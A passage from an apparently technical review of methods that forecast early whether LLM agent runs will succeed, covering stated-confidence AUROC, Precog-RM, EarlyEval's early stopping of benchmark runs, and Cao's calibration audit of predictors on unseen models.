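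Li and colleagues attribute the late rise to such changes of path. They searched the logs for phrases like "let me try a different approach" and found at least one in 87% of BrowseComp runs, and an average of 8.5 per run. On TerminalBench, where earlier commands have lasting effects, the figures were 50% and 2.1. They sorted one model's BrowseComp tasks into three groups by difficulty. Just before the last change of path, the AUROC of the model's confidence was between 0.49 and 0.57 in each group. Five steps later, it was between 0.74 and 0.82.

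This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because steps after the last change of path are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has more evidence about its answer. Nobody can tell during the run which change will be the last.

Some evidence of failure was available before the runs ended. Li and colleagues had a second model read prefixes of one agent's BrowseComp runs and look for patterns such as repeated unsuccessful searches. Halfway through, the second model's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's stated confidence. At the end, the agent's stated confidence was the better predictor (0.93 against 0.81). The second model may partly have recognised hard questions, on which any attempt would involve many failed searches.

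The comparison also measures progress as a share of the run's final length, which is unknown until the run ends. It leaves out how many steps the agent has taken without finding an answer, which a monitor can count during the run.

### Training an agent to recognise hard tasks sooner

Hathidara asked agents directly for the chance that the whole attempt would succeed. The target for the confidence cₜ at step t is

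cₜ ≈ P(Y = 1 | hₜ),

the same quantity that Shen and colleagues estimate by restarting runs.

The training uses a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which the agent makes several attempts at each task and learns from how they compare. Here it made six attempts per task. After each attempt, every step gets a reward that consists mainly of

1 − (cₜ − Y)².

If a run has a 1 in 3 chance of success, stating a confidence of 0.33 gives an expected reward of 0.78, while stating 0.9 gives 0.46. The agent therefore does best by stating the true probability. Smaller terms in the reward encourage the correct format and keep the confidences from all moving to the same extreme. The agent also gets credit for completing the task, so in principle it learns to act and forecast at the same time.

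A step from a successful run can get a higher score than one from a failed run because the task is easy, because of the step's position in the run, or because this attempt is going well. Hathidara separates these explanations by restricting which steps the AUROC compares. The table shows results for the first three steps on 128 unseen ALFWorld tasks.

| Comparison | Untrained agent | Four trained versions |
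|---|---|---|
| Any step from a success with any step from a failure | 0.689 | 0.737 to 0.790 |
| The same, with each step scored by its task's average confidence | 0.825 | 0.848 to 0.897 |
| Only successful and failed attempts at the same task | 0.606 | 0.585 to 0.661 |

Step number alone has an AUROC of 0.50 in this window, so position can't explain the gain in the first row. Among the most confident tenth of these early steps, the share from successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. Only 20% of all attempts succeeded.

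But the agent didn't become detectably better at distinguishing a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Hathidara had chosen in advance to use the within-task AUROC, which measures this ability, as the main test, and none of the four versions met the criterion. The test was not very sensitive, because only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training.

The improvement came from the agent recognising hard tasks sooner. Overall AUROC at the first action, before the agent had received any feedback, rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. At that point, attempts at the same task differ only in the chosen action, and within-task AUROC stayed close to 0.5.

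In TextWorld, training raised the within-task AUROC over the first three steps by 0.07 on tasks that allowed a direct comparison. But over all suitable tasks, the trained agent scored 0.506, below the 0.517 of an agent trained only to use the correct format. These results are weak evidence that the trained agent could predict which attempts would fail.

### The two results are compatible

Hathidara's early AUROCs of up to 0.79 need not contradict the values of about 0.6 that Li and colleagues report, because the two studies measure different things. Hathidara trained the agents and asked about the whole attempt, while Li and colleagues used untrained agents and, in most tests, asked about the next tool call. The tasks also differ. A text game gives the agent a clear goal and a list of allowed actions, whereas in web research one lucky search can rescue a run that looked hopeless.

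The two studies' results are closer when task difficulty is held roughly constant. Within-task AUROCs for Hathidara's agents were 0.59 to 0.66 in the first three steps. In the test by Li and colleagues, AUROCs within the difficulty groups were 0.49 to 0.57 before the last change of path. So neither study shows that an agent's own confidence can reliably identify a failing attempt early.

### Comparing a run with labelled attempts at the same task

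Precog-RM, the predictor in *Divergent Paths*, has an advantage that an agent's own confidence lacks: examples of how other attempts at the same task ended. A text encoder turns each action and each result into a vector, and a small transformer combines the vectors of a run into one. Precog-RM then averages the vectors of the labelled successes and, separately, those of the labelled failures. If a new run is at distance d₁ from the average success and d₀ from the average failure, its estimated chance of success is

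p = 1 / (1 + e^(d₁ − d₀)).

With distances of 1 and 2, p is 0.73. A new task requires no further training, only labelled runs.

The tests used 50 runs per task from each of three models. With about 33 labelled runs of the same task for comparison, Precog-RM had the following AUROCs on complete runs:

| Benchmark | AUROC across the three models |
|---|---|
| Tau2-Bench (customer service) | 0.925 to 0.950 |
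| BFCLv3 (function calls over several turns) | 0.873 to 0.923 |
| AgentClinic (diagnosis of simulated patients) | 0.777 to 0.865 |

These are within-task AUROCs, so differences in difficulty between tasks can't explain them. They are much higher than the within-task results for stated confidence, although these predictions come after the run has ended.

Much of this success comes from the labelled runs. On a customer-service task, the successful examples show which database changes solve the problem, so comparing a new run with them is a little like checking it against an answer key. Simpler classifiers fitted to the same runs did nearly as well on Tau2-Bench, where the best one in each case had an AUROC of 0.917 to 0.928. Precog-RM's main advantage is that it needs fewer examples. With two successes and two failures, it did at least as well as the best simple classifier with eight of each.

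This makes it suitable when an agent attempts the same task many times, as in training. It can't help with a user's new request, which has no labelled attempts.

### Early stops are less accurate than the threshold implies

A second version of Precog-RM learns from prefixes and can make a forecast after every step. It stops a run and predicts success if p rises above a threshold such as 0.9, or stops it and predicts failure if p falls below 0.1.

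The table shows what this means for 100 runs. The numbers of right and wrong stops are calculated from the published rates, and the savings at a threshold of 0.8 are approximate.

| Benchmark and threshold | Stopped early | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2-Bench, 0.9 | 45 | 38 | 7 | 0.84 | 20% |
| Tau2-Bench, 0.8 | 69 | 51 | 18 | 0.74 | about 40% |
| BFCLv3, 0.9 | 37 | 33 | 4 | 0.90 | 16% |
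| BFCLv3, 0.8 | 56 | 43 | 13 | 0.77 | about 32% |

If the probabilities were accurate at the moment of stopping, at least 90% of stops at a threshold of 0.9 would be correct. On Tau2-Bench only 84% were correct, so the predictor was overconfident. On BFCLv3 the share of correct stops just reached 90%. At a threshold of 0.8, it was less than 80% on both benchmarks.

Checking a run after every step and stopping once its score reaches a threshold can make predictions less accurate than the scores imply, even if the forecasts at each step are calibrated. Suppose ten runs score 0.9 at step 5, and nine of them succeed. At step 6, the same nine successes and a different failure score 0.9. The forecasts are calibrated at both steps, but a rule that stops a run and predicts success at 0.9 stops 11 runs and is right about only nine, or 82%. The threshold should therefore be chosen by how accurate the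 stops are on held-out runs. Even then, it may not suit an agent whose runs were not used to train the predictor.

Lowering the threshold saves more steps but adds many errors. Going from 0.9 to 0.8 adds about 13 correct stops and 11 wrong ones per 100 runs on Tau2-Bench, and about 10 correct and 9 wrong on BFCLv3. Some of the new errors may come from runs that the higher threshold would also have stopped, but later and with the correct prediction.

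On AgentClinic, early predictions were close to chance at every threshold, even though the evaluation excluded cases where removing the medical tests made no clear difference to the agent's success. The agent can often reach a diagnosis from the model's medical knowledge, so its questions and test results may be of little use in predicting whether the diagnosis will be right. Precog-RM did at least stop fewer of these runs, 25% at a threshold of 0.8.

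### What a wrong stop costs

Stopping a run because it will probably succeed makes sense only in training, where the predicted outcome can replace the real one as a reward. A user still needs the agent to finish the work. The savings in the table include runs stopped for predicted success as well as predicted failure, so they overstate what a monitor could save in ordinary use.

Training can tolerate some runs being stopped wrongly. *Divergent Paths* reports training Qwen3-8B on Tau2-Bench's retail tasks with GRPO. Normal training raised its success rate on test tasks from 20.8% to 35.0%. A cautious stopping rule saved 10.1% of the computation and reached 35.6%. A more aggressive rule, which also used labelled runs collected beforehand, saved 47.3% and reached 31.9%, about four fifths of the normal improvement. Saving 63.0% left the success rate at 28.3%. With only three training runs per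 setting, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

For a user, the main risk of stopping a run early is losing one that would have succeeded. Whether to take that risk depends on the alternative to continuing. Shen and colleagues compare V(hₜ), the chance of success if the run continues, with R, the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds within the remaining steps. Restarting raises the chance of success only if R is greater than V(hₜ).

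Suppose V(hₜ) is 0.1. If a fresh attempt would succeed 60% of the time, the agent should start again. If it would also succeed only 10% of the time, restarting gains nothing, though giving up might still save money. Knowing that a task is hard therefore can't justify a restart, because R, the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds, is low too.

Shen and colleagues estimate that restarting a run once R exceeds V(hₜ) by at least 0.10 would raise the expected success rate on the affected tasks from 0.44 to 0.57. The estimate assumes that the rule never stops a run that would have succeeded. Restarting at the first mistake marked by one of the four OpenAI models would lower the rate by 0.03 to 0.08, partly because some of the models also marked mistakes in successful runs.

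In 240 real restarts, eight for each of 30 failed runs, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if the original runs had continued from the same points. An accurate early forecast would therefore be valuable, but finding these restart points took hundreds of continuations per run, which used far more computing time than a restart could save.

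## Applying a trained predictor to an agent it has not seen

Someone who switches to a newly released model has no labelled runs from it, so they must use a predictor trained on other agents. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor designed for this situation. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026), a single-author preprint, checks whether such a predictor's confidence stays accurate on a new agent.

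### EarlyEval ends benchmark runs early

Evaluating a leading model once on SWE-bench Verified costs roughly $700 to $950, and developers repeat the evaluation whenever they change their agent. EarlyEval reduces this cost by ending a run once its outcome looks nearly certain and recording the predicted outcome as the result. In one example, an agent fixed a bug with a one-line edit at step 23, then spent 22 more steps on tests without changing the source code again.

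EarlyEval trains on finished runs by other agents on the same benchmark. It cuts each run into prefixes, labels each prefix with the run's final outcome, and weights the prefixes so that long runs count no more than short ones.

It computes 115 numerical features of the agent's behaviour from each prefix. Unlike Holistic Trajectory Calibration, it needs no token probabilities, and many of its features count steps, errors and repetition directly:

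| What the features measure | Examples |
|---|---|
| Steps and actions | Steps so far; tool calls; file views, searches, edits, tests and submissions; the step at which each kind of event first occurred, and the steps since it last did |
| Errors | Whether the latest step returned an error; the error rate; whether each of nine error types has occurred, such as a syntax error or timeout; the latest and lowest number of test failures, and whether that number is falling |
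| Repetition and stalling | Repeated actions, searches and file views; the length of the current streak without an edit, or of reading only |
| Reversals and risky habits | Undone edits; submission without a test; edits after submission |

Another 320 features summarize the words in five blocks of text: the task description, all actions so far, the latest action, all feedback so far and the latest feedback. On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval also has 82 features based on the correct patch, such as whether the agent has opened the right files. Cao left these out so that no information from the correct patch could leak into the features.

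When Shi and colleagues removed all the behavioural features, the share of runs that EarlyEval ended early fell from 34.8% to 23.4%. Removing only the 17 features for errors and test results changed almost nothing. This doesn't show that errors are uninformative, because other feature groups also contain error counts and the feedback text contains the error messages.

### Two tree models and a fitted sigmoid

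EarlyEval uses two models made of gradient-boosted decision trees, one to estimate the chance of success and the other the chance of failure. Each tree sorts prefixes by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent has made an edit yet, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

A sigmoid then turns each model's raw score into a probability by rescaling the score's log-odds with a fitted slope, a, and intercept, b.

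The run stops the first time either probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.95. This stop is a success call or a failure call. If neither probability does, the agent finishes normally.

Shi and colleagues argue that using two models lets evidence for success and for failure build up separately. A single model would probably do much the same if runs were classed as successes when their predicted probability of success was above 0.95 and as failures when it was below 0.05, because both models use the same features and two calibrated probabilities of opposite outcomes should add up to about 1.

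The choice of trees seems to matter more. Logistic regression on the same features made calls on only 9.7% of runs, and 56.2% of those calls were wrong. Logistic regression did better than boosted trees in the tests of Holistic Trajectory Calibration, but it had about 400 training runs there and more than 7,000 here.

### New frameworks are harder than new models

Shi and colleagues held out one agent at a time and trained on the rest. In one test on TerminalBench, they also removed every training run that used the held-out agent's model, and in another, every training run that used its framework. The table shows the share of runs that received each kind of call and, after the slash, the share of those calls that were right.

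| Benchmark and what was new | Threshold | Success calls | Failure calls | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, model | 0.95 | 20.4% / 93.9% | 14.4% / 96.7% | 26.0% |
| TerminalBench, model | 0.90 | 1.6% / 82.7% | 19.3% / 89.4% | 25.4% |
| TerminalBench, framework | 0.85 | 6.2% / 69.0% | 11.2% / 91.8% | 17.7% |
| Toolathlon, model | 0.90 | None | 27.6% / 96.6% | 23.0% |

When a calibrated predictor calls a run a success at a threshold of 0.85, it should be right at least 85% of the time. Success calls were less accurate than their thresholds implied on both SWE-bench Verified and TerminalBench. The gap was largest for a new framework, where a threshold of 0.85 gave an accuracy of 69%. Shi and colleagues suggest that the framework determines the rhythm of a run, which many behavioural features depend on. They chose each threshold after seeing the results, so the true performance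 may be slightly worse than the table shows.

EarlyEval reproduces an agent's overall success rate better than it predicts individual runs. On SWE-bench Verified, about 1.2% of all runs were failures that it counted as successes, and about 0.5% were successes that it counted as failures. These errors partly cancel, so the average measured success rate rose by only 0.8 percentage points. That is good enough for comparing versions of an agent, the use Shi and colleagues intend, but the cancellation doesn't help someone who relies on a single patch.

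### The agent is new, but the tasks are familiar

The training agents had attempted the same tasks as the new agent, so the predictor could learn which tasks are hard. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) found that on SWE-bench Verified, a score based only on how hard each issue was for other models had an AUROC of 0.92, while predictors that read part of the run reached about 0.62. Once they accounted for issue difficulty and model ability, the gain from reading the run was statistically equivalent to zero.

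That result comes from Shi and Assunção's own predictors, so it doesn't settle what EarlyEval learned. EarlyEval's ablation tests don't settle it either, because none removed every feature that could identify a task. Removing the text features left the size of the correct patch and the name of the repository, and removing the features based on the correct patch left the task description. Even the behavioural features include the length of the task text, which is the same in every attempt at a task. EarlyEval stops adding trees when they no longer improve its predictions on held-out runs, which limits memorization but doesn't prevent it.

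A useful baseline would be to predict each result from the other agents' success rate on the task, without running the new agent. Shi and colleagues did not report this baseline. Another remedy is to include pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task in the training, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues do in their system FailFast–RestartSmart, so that knowing the task's difficulty doesn't help to tell the two runs apart.

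### Cao's audit of ten models

Cao used 4,989 public runs in which ten models attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Cao held out each model in turn, trained a predictor on the other nine models' runs, and used it to make predictions about the held-out model's runs at a threshold of 0.95.

The EarlyEval release contains code but no trained models, so Cao fitted new ones. The trees were larger and less restricted than those in Shi and colleagues' paper, and they predicted outcomes for 57% of runs instead of 35%. The audit therefore tests a predictor closely similar to the published one, but not identical to it.

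| | Calls | Right | Mean confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 2,465 | 94.6% | 0.966 | 0.019 |
| Failure | 357 | 85.4% | 0.961 | 0.106 |

The other 2,167 runs received no call. The gap is the mean confidence minus the share of calls that were right, so a positive gap means overconfidence. Some of the overconfidence may come from the stopping rule, as with Precog-RM, in which case it would also appear on agents the predictor has seen.

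### Correcting for a different base rate

A new agent's success rate may differ from that of the agents the predictor was trained on. *Failure as a Process*, for example, reports success rates from 19% to 45% across 21 combinations of model and framework.

Suppose 70% of the training runs succeeded, and a pattern of behaviour appeared in 57% of the successes and 7% of the failures. The new agent succeeds 50% of the time, but the pattern appears in the same percentages of its successes and failures.

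| | Successes with the pattern | Failures with the pattern | Chance of success given the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 training runs | 399 of 700 | 21 of 300 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 runs by the new agent | 285 of 500 | 35 of 500 | 0.89 |

The predictor has learned to answer 0.95 when it finds the pattern, but for the new agent the right answer is 0.89. The correction multiplies the odds of success by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old:

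new odds = old odds × [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)],

where p is the success rate in training and q is the new agent's. Here the old odds are 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, and the ratio is 1 / (0.7 / 0.3) = 0.43. The new odds are about 8.1, which is a probability of 0.89. For a failure score the ratio is inverted, so a 0.95 chance of failure rises to 0.98.

Cao took the correction from Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*. The correction assumes that only the base rate has changed. Their example is a disease that becomes more common but causes the same symptoms.

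This assumption is doubtful for agents, because an agent that fails more often may also fail in different ways, for example by submitting wrong patches that pass its own tests. If the pattern appeared in 15% of the new agent's failures instead of 7%, it would appear in 285 successes and 75 failures. The true chance of success would be 0.79, but the corrected score would still be 0.89.

### The correction needs a success rate that a new user lacks

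Cao calculated each new agent's success rate from the outcomes of the same runs that the predictor was scored on. Cao calls this an "oracle" correction and uses it only to diagnose errors. A user who already knew those outcomes would not need predictions.

It is possible to estimate the rate without labels. In the example, the pattern appears in 42% of training runs but only 32% of the new agent's runs, which anyone can count. Solving

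0.57q + 0.07(1 − q) = 0.32

gives q = 0.5. Alexandari and colleagues' method does the same with a full range of scores. It corrects every score using a guess at the base rate, takes the average of the corrected scores as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing.

This requires calibrated original scores and again assumes that successes and failures look the same as before. In the version where 15% of failures show the pattern, the estimate would be 0.58 instead of 0.5, and the corrected score would be 0.92 instead of 0.79. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) weakens the calibration requirement but makes the same assumption about how successes and failures look. Both studies tested their methods on images, not on agents.

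Labelling a random sample is safer. With 50 labelled runs and a true success rate of 50%, the estimated rate has a standard error of 7 percentage points. An error of that size would move the corrected score in the example from 0.89 to 0.86 or 0.92.

### One model produced most of the correction's effect

The correction reduced the overall gap from 0.106 to 0.042 for predictions of failure, and from 0.019 to 0.017 for predictions of success. At first sight, different base rates explain most of the overconfidence about failure.

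But almost all of the reduction comes from one model, gemini-3-pro, whose runs are all labeled "success". All 25 failure calls on this model therefore count as wrong, nearly half of the 52 wrong failure calls in the audit. The correction removes the error completely, because a success rate of 100% lowers every failure score to 0.

Without gemini-3-pro, 91.9% of the predictions of failure were correct and the gap was already 0.042 before any correction. The correction therefore did not reduce the overall gap on the other nine models. The labels for gemini-3-pro are also suspicious because they give it an implausible perfect score on SWE-bench Verified, where the leading agents in Mehtiyev and Assunção's study solved about 78% of the tasks. If some of these labels are wrong, they also affected the training of the predictors for the other nine models.

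Cao recognised that this model was a special case and excluded it from the tests of individual agents, though not from the overall gaps.

### Two errors persisted

After the correction, the largest remaining error was in success calls for gpt-5-mini. The predictor made 235 of these calls with a mean confidence of 0.969, but only 184 (78.3%) were right. Correcting for gpt-5-mini's lower success rate reduced the mean confidence to 0.925, which was still 14 points too high. Runs by gpt-5-mini accounted for 51 of the 132 wrong success calls. For the eight models other than gpt-5-mini and gemini-3-pro, 95.9% of success calls were right, close to the overall mean confidence of 0.966.

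The second error was in failure calls for claude-opus-4.6, which had a gap of 0.111 before the correction and 0.105 after it. This is much weaker evidence, because it rests on 41 calls, about six of which were wrong.

To check these errors, Cao held out two models at a time and scored both with a single predictor trained on the other eight. Each model appears in nine of the 45 pairs. The median corrected gap was 0.138 for gpt-5-mini's success calls and 0.111 for claude-opus-4.6's failure calls, and neither gap ever changed sign. Both errors also appeared when Cao split the tasks into two halves.

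The split is the more convincing test for claude-opus-4.6, with gaps of 0.087 and 0.114 on separate sets of tasks. Repeating the test with different training models reuses the same runs by the model under test, so it can show that the error doesn't depend on which other models were in the training data, but it can't rule out an unlucky set of runs. Another model, claude-4.5-opus-high, had an equally large failure gap in the first test (0.111 after correction) but did not meet Cao's criteria for persistence in the second.

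A higher threshold did not help gpt-5-mini. Its corrected gap grew from 0.11 at a threshold of 0.90 to 0.17 at 0.975.

Cao did not look for the cause, but a plausible one is that the predictor had already seen the same tasks in training. If most training agents solved a task, the predictor may also predict success for gpt-5-mini, a weaker model that sometimes fails on such tasks. Likewise, claude-opus-4.6 may solve some tasks that most of the training agents failed. This explanation is consistent with the correction, which shows that gpt-5-mini solved fewer tasks than the training agents and claude-opus-4.6 solved more. Across the nine models other than gemini-3-pro, errors in predictions of success tended to be larger for weaker models (rank correlation −0.71), and errors in predictions of failure tended to be larger for stronger ones (+0.51).

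### No broad differences between agents

Cao used the same pairs to test whether the predictor's errors generally differ between agents. Within a pair, the corrected gaps differed by a median of 0.018 for success calls and 0.039 for failure calls. Cao had decided in advance that a median below 0.05 would not count as broad heterogeneity.

This is compatible with the large error for gpt-5-mini, because that model appears in only nine of the 45 pairs and so has little effect on the median. The result for failure calls is also about what chance would produce. If two agents each received 40 failure calls and the predictor's true accuracy was 92% for both, its measured accuracy would still typically differ between them by about 0.04.

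The audit therefore suggests that predictions of success remain accurate for most new models on these tasks but can be badly wrong for an occasional one. It includes too few predictions of failure to compare their accuracy across agents with much confidence.

### The TerminalBench test was inconclusive

Cao repeated the audit on 15,889 TerminalBench runs by 29 models, all in one framework. Only one model received the minimum of 20 success calls. Failure calls were more common, and 27 models received enough of them. For those models, the median size of the corrected gap was 0.010.

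The only clearly large gap was −0.106, for gemini-3-pro-preview, and the correction produced most of it. All 23 predictions of failure for this model were right, and their confidence before the correction must have been at least 0.95, so the original gap was at most 0.05 in size. The correction lowered the mean confidence to 0.894.

For gpt-5-mini, the predictor made no success calls, so the test cannot show whether the error on SWE-bench Verified would recur. For claude-opus-4.6, it made 45 failure calls, and 36 of them were correct. The corrected gap was 0.062, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.26. The interval is wide partly because the calls came from only 14 tasks.

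The uncorrected gap matters more to a user who doesn't know the new agent's success rate. All 45 calls had a confidence of at least 0.95 and 80% were right, so that gap was at least 0.15.

### What to check on a new agent

Before relying on early calls, a user can let the new agent finish a sample of runs while the predictor records the calls it would have made. Success and failure calls need separate checks, since gpt-5-mini's problem affected only success calls. The sample also shows whether the predictor makes any calls at all. This check is especially important if the new agent uses a framework absent from the training data.

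Suppose a predictor's stated accuracy is 95% and the user wants to find out whether its true accuracy is only 85%. With 52 predictions of one kind, a reasonable rule is to flag the predictor if six or more are wrong. If the true accuracy is 95%, this rule gives a false alarm about 4% of the time. If the true accuracy is 85%, it detects the shortfall about 81% of the time. Detecting a 5-point gap would require roughly 150 predictions.

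The number of runs needed to collect 52 calls depends on how often the predictor makes them:

| Kind of call | Runs needed at the call rate in Cao's audit | Runs needed at EarlyEval's published call rate |
|---|---|---|
| Success | About 105 | About 255 |
| Failure | About 730 | About 360 |

At the rate in Cao's audit, one pass over all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks would not produce enough failure calls. Repeating tasks would produce more calls, but each would provide less information because attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome.

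This check needs labels only for the runs with calls, so if a person must judge each result, 52 judgements are enough for one kind of call. Estimating the agent's success rate for the base-rate correction requires labels for a random sample of all runs, including those without a call.

Cao did not test any remedy for a gap. The simplest remedy is to ignore the unreliable kind of call for that agent and let those runs finish. With enough labelled runs from the new agent, a user could instead refit the sigmoid's a and b, which would also correct for the difference in base rates.
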